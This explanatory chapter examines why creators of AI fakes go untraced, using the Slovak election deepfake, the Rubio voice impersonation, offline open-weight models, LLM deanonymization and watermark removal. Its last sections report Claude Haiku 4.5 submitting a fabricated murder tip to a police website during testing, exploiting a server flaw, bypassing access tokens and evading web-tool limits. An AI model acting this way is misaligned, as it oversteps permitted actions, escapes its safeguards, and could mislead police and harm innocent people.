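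## Where tracing failed: a Slovak election recording, a false Marco Rubio and an AI's police tip

Registration rules and reference numbers help only when investigators can reach a company that holds the matching record. In 2023 someone faked a recording of a conversation between two well-known Slovaks, and in 2025 someone impersonated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Both cases drew far more official attention than most victims' cases do, yet nobody appears to have publicly identified either creator.

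### Two minutes before an election

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a 2-minute-13-second video began spreading online. It showed still photos of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist, while voices like theirs discussed buying votes. The conversation never took place. *Fake voices of Europe*, a case study from the International Press Institute, quotes Tódová as saying, "It sounded like my voice."

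The video was easy to trace at first because the people who spread it used their own names. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, gave it its largest audience on Facebook. About three hours earlier, at 12:05 p.m., the former justice minister Štefan Harabin had posted it on his Telegram channel. Telegram showed that he had forwarded it from an account called "Gabika Ha". That account was private, so outsiders could not see where its owner had got the video or whether it had already circulated in closed groups.

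Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, found that Harabin had forwarded posts from this account 27 times since July 2021. One set of photos showed him meeting supporters at a festival, and whoever posted them seems to have spent the day with him. When Kőváry Sólymos asked him whether the account belonged to his wife, who has a similar first name, he hung up. This suggests that the account holder knew Harabin, but it doesn't establish who the account holder was. It is also no evidence of who made the recording, since the account holder could have received the file from somebody else.

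Telegram had kept the file's metadata, but the only useful entry was a creation time of 10:04 that morning. That is when somebody saved the video, but the audio could be older.

The timing also added to suspicion of Russia. The same morning, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of interfering in the election to help Progressive Slovakia. IPI gives two Slovak times for the Russian state news agency's report of the accusation, 9:43 and 10:43. The later one must be right, because IPI also gives the Moscow time as 11:43, and Moscow is one hour ahead of Bratislava in September. The video file therefore existed 39 minutes before the agency's report, though the intelligence service may have published its own statement earlier.

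Slovak parties had been warning of a rigged election for months, so two unconnected groups could easily have picked the same theme, though the creator may have known what was coming. Daniel Milo, then head of the interior ministry's centre for countering hybrid threats, said officials could not prove a connection. IPI presents the episode as an example of how Russia wages information war, but the evidence about who made the video does not support that claim.

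### Three police inquiries

Slovak police warned the public about manipulated recordings within hours, but they were much slower to look for the creator. CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, written by two fact-checkers, says the police first decided that the recording was too unconvincing to justify a criminal investigation. In January 2024 prosecutors rejected Tódová's request for an investigation. By March a prosecutor had decided to investigate, according to Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia*.

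Police then questioned the administrator of a Facebook group and Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was. They did not interview Harabin or ask technical experts to analyse the metadata. In October 2024 they halted the investigation, saying they could not find the perpetrator. Tódová complained, and the prosecutor ordered a third inquiry, focused on the recording's author. No result appears to be public.

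The inquiry traced the video to a Telegram account called Gabika Ha but did not identify its owner. "Could not track down" overstates the effort, since the inquiry never questioned Harabin, who forwarded the video. Telegram normally requires a phone number to open an account, and CEDMO's report mentions no attempt to get the number used for Gabika Ha. Telegram might well have ignored the request, but a court could at least have asked Harabin how he knew the account. The account has since disappeared.

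Other cloned voices from the same campaign needed no tracing because their publishers did not hide. The AI Incident Database records that the extremist outlet Kulturblog released a fake endorsement in the voice of President Zuzana Čaputová, and that the far-right Republic Movement put cloned voices in two of its propaganda videos. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an academic article on the Slovak case, draws attention to the role politicians play in amplifying misinformation. Harabin and Marček were identifiable from the first afternoon, so a victim who also wanted to know who spread the recording had two names.

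### A false Secretary of State

In mid-June 2025, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable reported by Reuters (*Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald). The impostor used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and left voicemails for at least two of the five. One target also received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The department warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July (Fortune, 2025).

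The cable said the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts", a motive that fits a foreign spy as well as an ordinary fraudster. US authorities did not know who was responsible, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. Government Technology reported that the State Department was investigating and would not give details. In a letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP seem to have asked whom the department suspected. They also asked about authentication for official messages, which would help a foreign minister recognise a fake but would not reveal who sent it.

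No one seems to have been publicly accused by name. That is weaker evidence that tracing failed than it was in the Slovak case, because a government that had traced the messages to a foreign intelligence service might prefer not to say so.

Signal was a good choice for someone who wanted to stay hidden. The company says it can tell police little more than when an account was registered and when it last connected, and it has no message contents or contact lists. The ordinary text message may have been a better lead because phone companies keep records of the sending number, though that number could still have belonged to a prepaid phone or an internet calling service. The voicemails were also on the recipients' phones, and an analysis like Pindrop's of the Biden robocall might have identified the voice-cloning tool. If the tool was a commercial service, it could have had a payment record.

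### A model on the creator's own computer

Investigators may also have no AI company to ask about a creator. With an open-weight model and a good graphics card, a creator can generate pictures or speech on a home computer, without an internet connection once the model is downloaded.

| Evidence | Commercial service | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | The provider's records | None |
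| Prompts and outputs | The provider's servers, for as long as it keeps them | The creator's own disk, until he deletes them |
| Watermark or metadata | The provider adds it | Present only if the creator leaves it in |
| Reports to police | The provider may notice and report | Nobody is watching |

The watermark is missing mostly because the user controls the software. The original release of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image model, included code to watermark its pictures, and a user could disable it by removing one line. Developers can make the watermark harder to remove by training it into the model, as with Stable Signature. A determined user can still retrain that part of the model or choose a different model. The website that hosts the model files may log downloads, but a popular model's log would include a huge number of people who did nothing wrong.

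In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, warned that offenders could download everything they needed to generate such images offline, where no company could see what they were doing. Police have still made arrests, usually because the offender eventually contacted somebody.

In May 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, and alleged that he had sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. The model had no provider that could have reported him, but Instagram reported his account to NCMEC, which led police to him.

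Payments and customers can also help investigators trace a creator. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation led by Danish police. The main suspect, a Dane, allegedly distributed AI-made abuse images through a website he ran, and users paid a small fee online for the password. Investigators had identified 273 suspects and seized 173 devices. They could follow the site and its members without first finding out which model had made the images.

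A seized computer can also be better evidence than a provider's log. It may hold the model, the prompts, the rejected attempts and the victim's original photos, which helps show who created the picture as well as who posted it. But police need a suspect before they can get a warrant for the computer, and somebody who makes one fake, posts it through a VPN and tells nobody gives them little to start from.

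### Identification by writing style

Investigators have long compared writing samples to identify authors, and they can do the same with the text an anonymous account posts. The traditional method, stylometry, measures habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "while" or where they put commas. It works best with a short list of suspects and plenty of text from each. Large language models let investigators search among many more people, partly because the models can also use what a person writes about.

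In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built a three-step system. A model first extracts revealing details from an account's posts, such as a job, a city or a hobby. The system then searches a large set of other profiles for the closest matches in meaning. Finally, a model compares the best candidates in detail and rejects doubtful ones. The researchers tested the system on cases where they already knew the answers, for example by matching users of the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and by splitting one person's Reddit history into two artificial accounts.

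In the best case, the system found 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, so one in ten of the matches it reported was wrong. The best older method found almost none at that precision. If 1,000 anonymous accounts each had a true match, the system would identify 680 correctly and attach the wrong name to about 76.

That error rate could be much higher in a real investigation. If the creator has never written anything under his own name, he isn't among the candidates, and every name the system returns belongs to an innocent person. The same weakness affects the earlier experiment by Desai and colleagues, in which a model identified from memory who had written Reddit comments.

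The method also needs no subpoena, so a private person who wants to expose a critic can run it on public posts without notifying the critic or going before a judge. The protections in *Dendrite* and *Cahill* don't apply, because they cover demands for a company's records. For whistleblowers, this is probably a bigger change than anything in the rules on watermarks.

The method works less well on AI-written text because its style comes mostly from the model. At best, as in Desai and colleagues' tests, the style may reveal which company's model wrote the text. Spelling mistakes the creator made in the prompt may not appear in the output. Some clues survive, such as a fact that only a few people knew or an interest in one victim.

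A creator can also ask an AI to imitate someone else's style. The Rubio messages imitated Rubio's writing, so even a perfect style comparison would have pointed to Rubio. The script of the Slovak recording is similarly a poor sample of its writer's own style, because the writer was inventing casual talk for two other people.

### A murder tip that no person wrote

In a 2026 case, the anonymous author was an AI model, and no person had asked for what it wrote. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form as though it might have information about a real killing and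 submitted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the text as a made-up eyewitness account.

The police did not trace the tip, because they didn't know it existed. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Novaknown reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that the company told the police on 7 October. The police then found the submission in the site's records.

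Most of the delay therefore came before anybody at Anthropic knew. The logs had contained the evidence since July, but a person or a program had to check for the right thing to find it. A false tip also looks much like a completed task, which may be why nobody noticed sooner. The remaining nine days are harder to excuse, because the company already knew that a police force had false information about a murder. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the department complained it had heard nothing for months.

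If a detective had read the tip and tried to find the witness, the website's records might have led to a network address used by Anthropic or its cloud supplier. The text itself would have been little help, because Anthropic did not announce its watermark for Claude's writing until August, and a short tip would probably not have given a reliable result anyway.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour the company had found, including the submission of sensitive forms. In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data protected by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. The company says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the Philadelphia tip, but mainly because of a spam filter.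 If the tip had reached a detective and described a recognisable person, an innocent man might have had to explain where he was on the night of a murder.

### Who answers for it

It is hard to say who the creator was. Anthropic's staff used the model, but apparently none of them chose the police website, wrote the story or decided to send it. The model cannot stand trial or pay damages. An employee who only started the test would be an unlikely defendant, because crimes such as making a false report generally require knowing that the information is false.

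It makes more sense to hold the company responsible, because it chose to run the test on other people's live websites. It could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting forms. According to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic accepts in its report that clearer limits in the test tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that real users give vague instructions every day. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has changed its training and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

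The same thing could happen to a customer. Suppose a man tells an AI agent to "help with neighbourhood safety" and leaves it running overnight, and it sends the police a false accusation against his neighbour. The provider's log would lead to his account, and the payment card would be his. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that he had made a malicious report, although he had never seen it. The log would need to show what he asked for as well as what the agent did. He may still be liable to the neighbour for giving a careless instruction, even though he did not lie to the police.

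If he had run the agent on an open-weight model at home, no company would have had a log to review. The police would have received an anonymous accusation, and the man might not have known he was its source.

### The cases that go unreported

People know about the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic disclosed it, and about the two impersonations because the targets included a party leader and a Secretary of State. An untraced fake of a shop assistant seldom makes the news, because no one has been arrested and the victim may have good reasons not to talk to a reporter.

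This selection can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful fakes and investigators trace 50. The press covers 40 of the 50 solved cases but only 10 of the 950 unsolved ones. Of the 50 cases in the press, 40 are solved, so a reader might conclude that tracing works 80% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

Selection also affects which methods look useful. Arrests often follow from a recovery phone number, an app-store receipt or a boast to a friend, so news reports mostly cover creators who made such mistakes. Nobody can tell from press coverage whether more careful creators are rare or common. A smaller, opposite bias hides some successful traces, because schools and companies sometimes identify a creator and deal with him privately, and a juvenile court may keep his name secret.

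A better estimate would start from complaints instead of arrests. A police force could count every report of a sexual deepfake or cloned voice it received in a year, then record how many were traced to an account, how many to a person and how many to the wrong person. xAI's count of arrests that followed its reports comes closest among the cases here, but it covers only one company's reports and does not count mistaken identifications.
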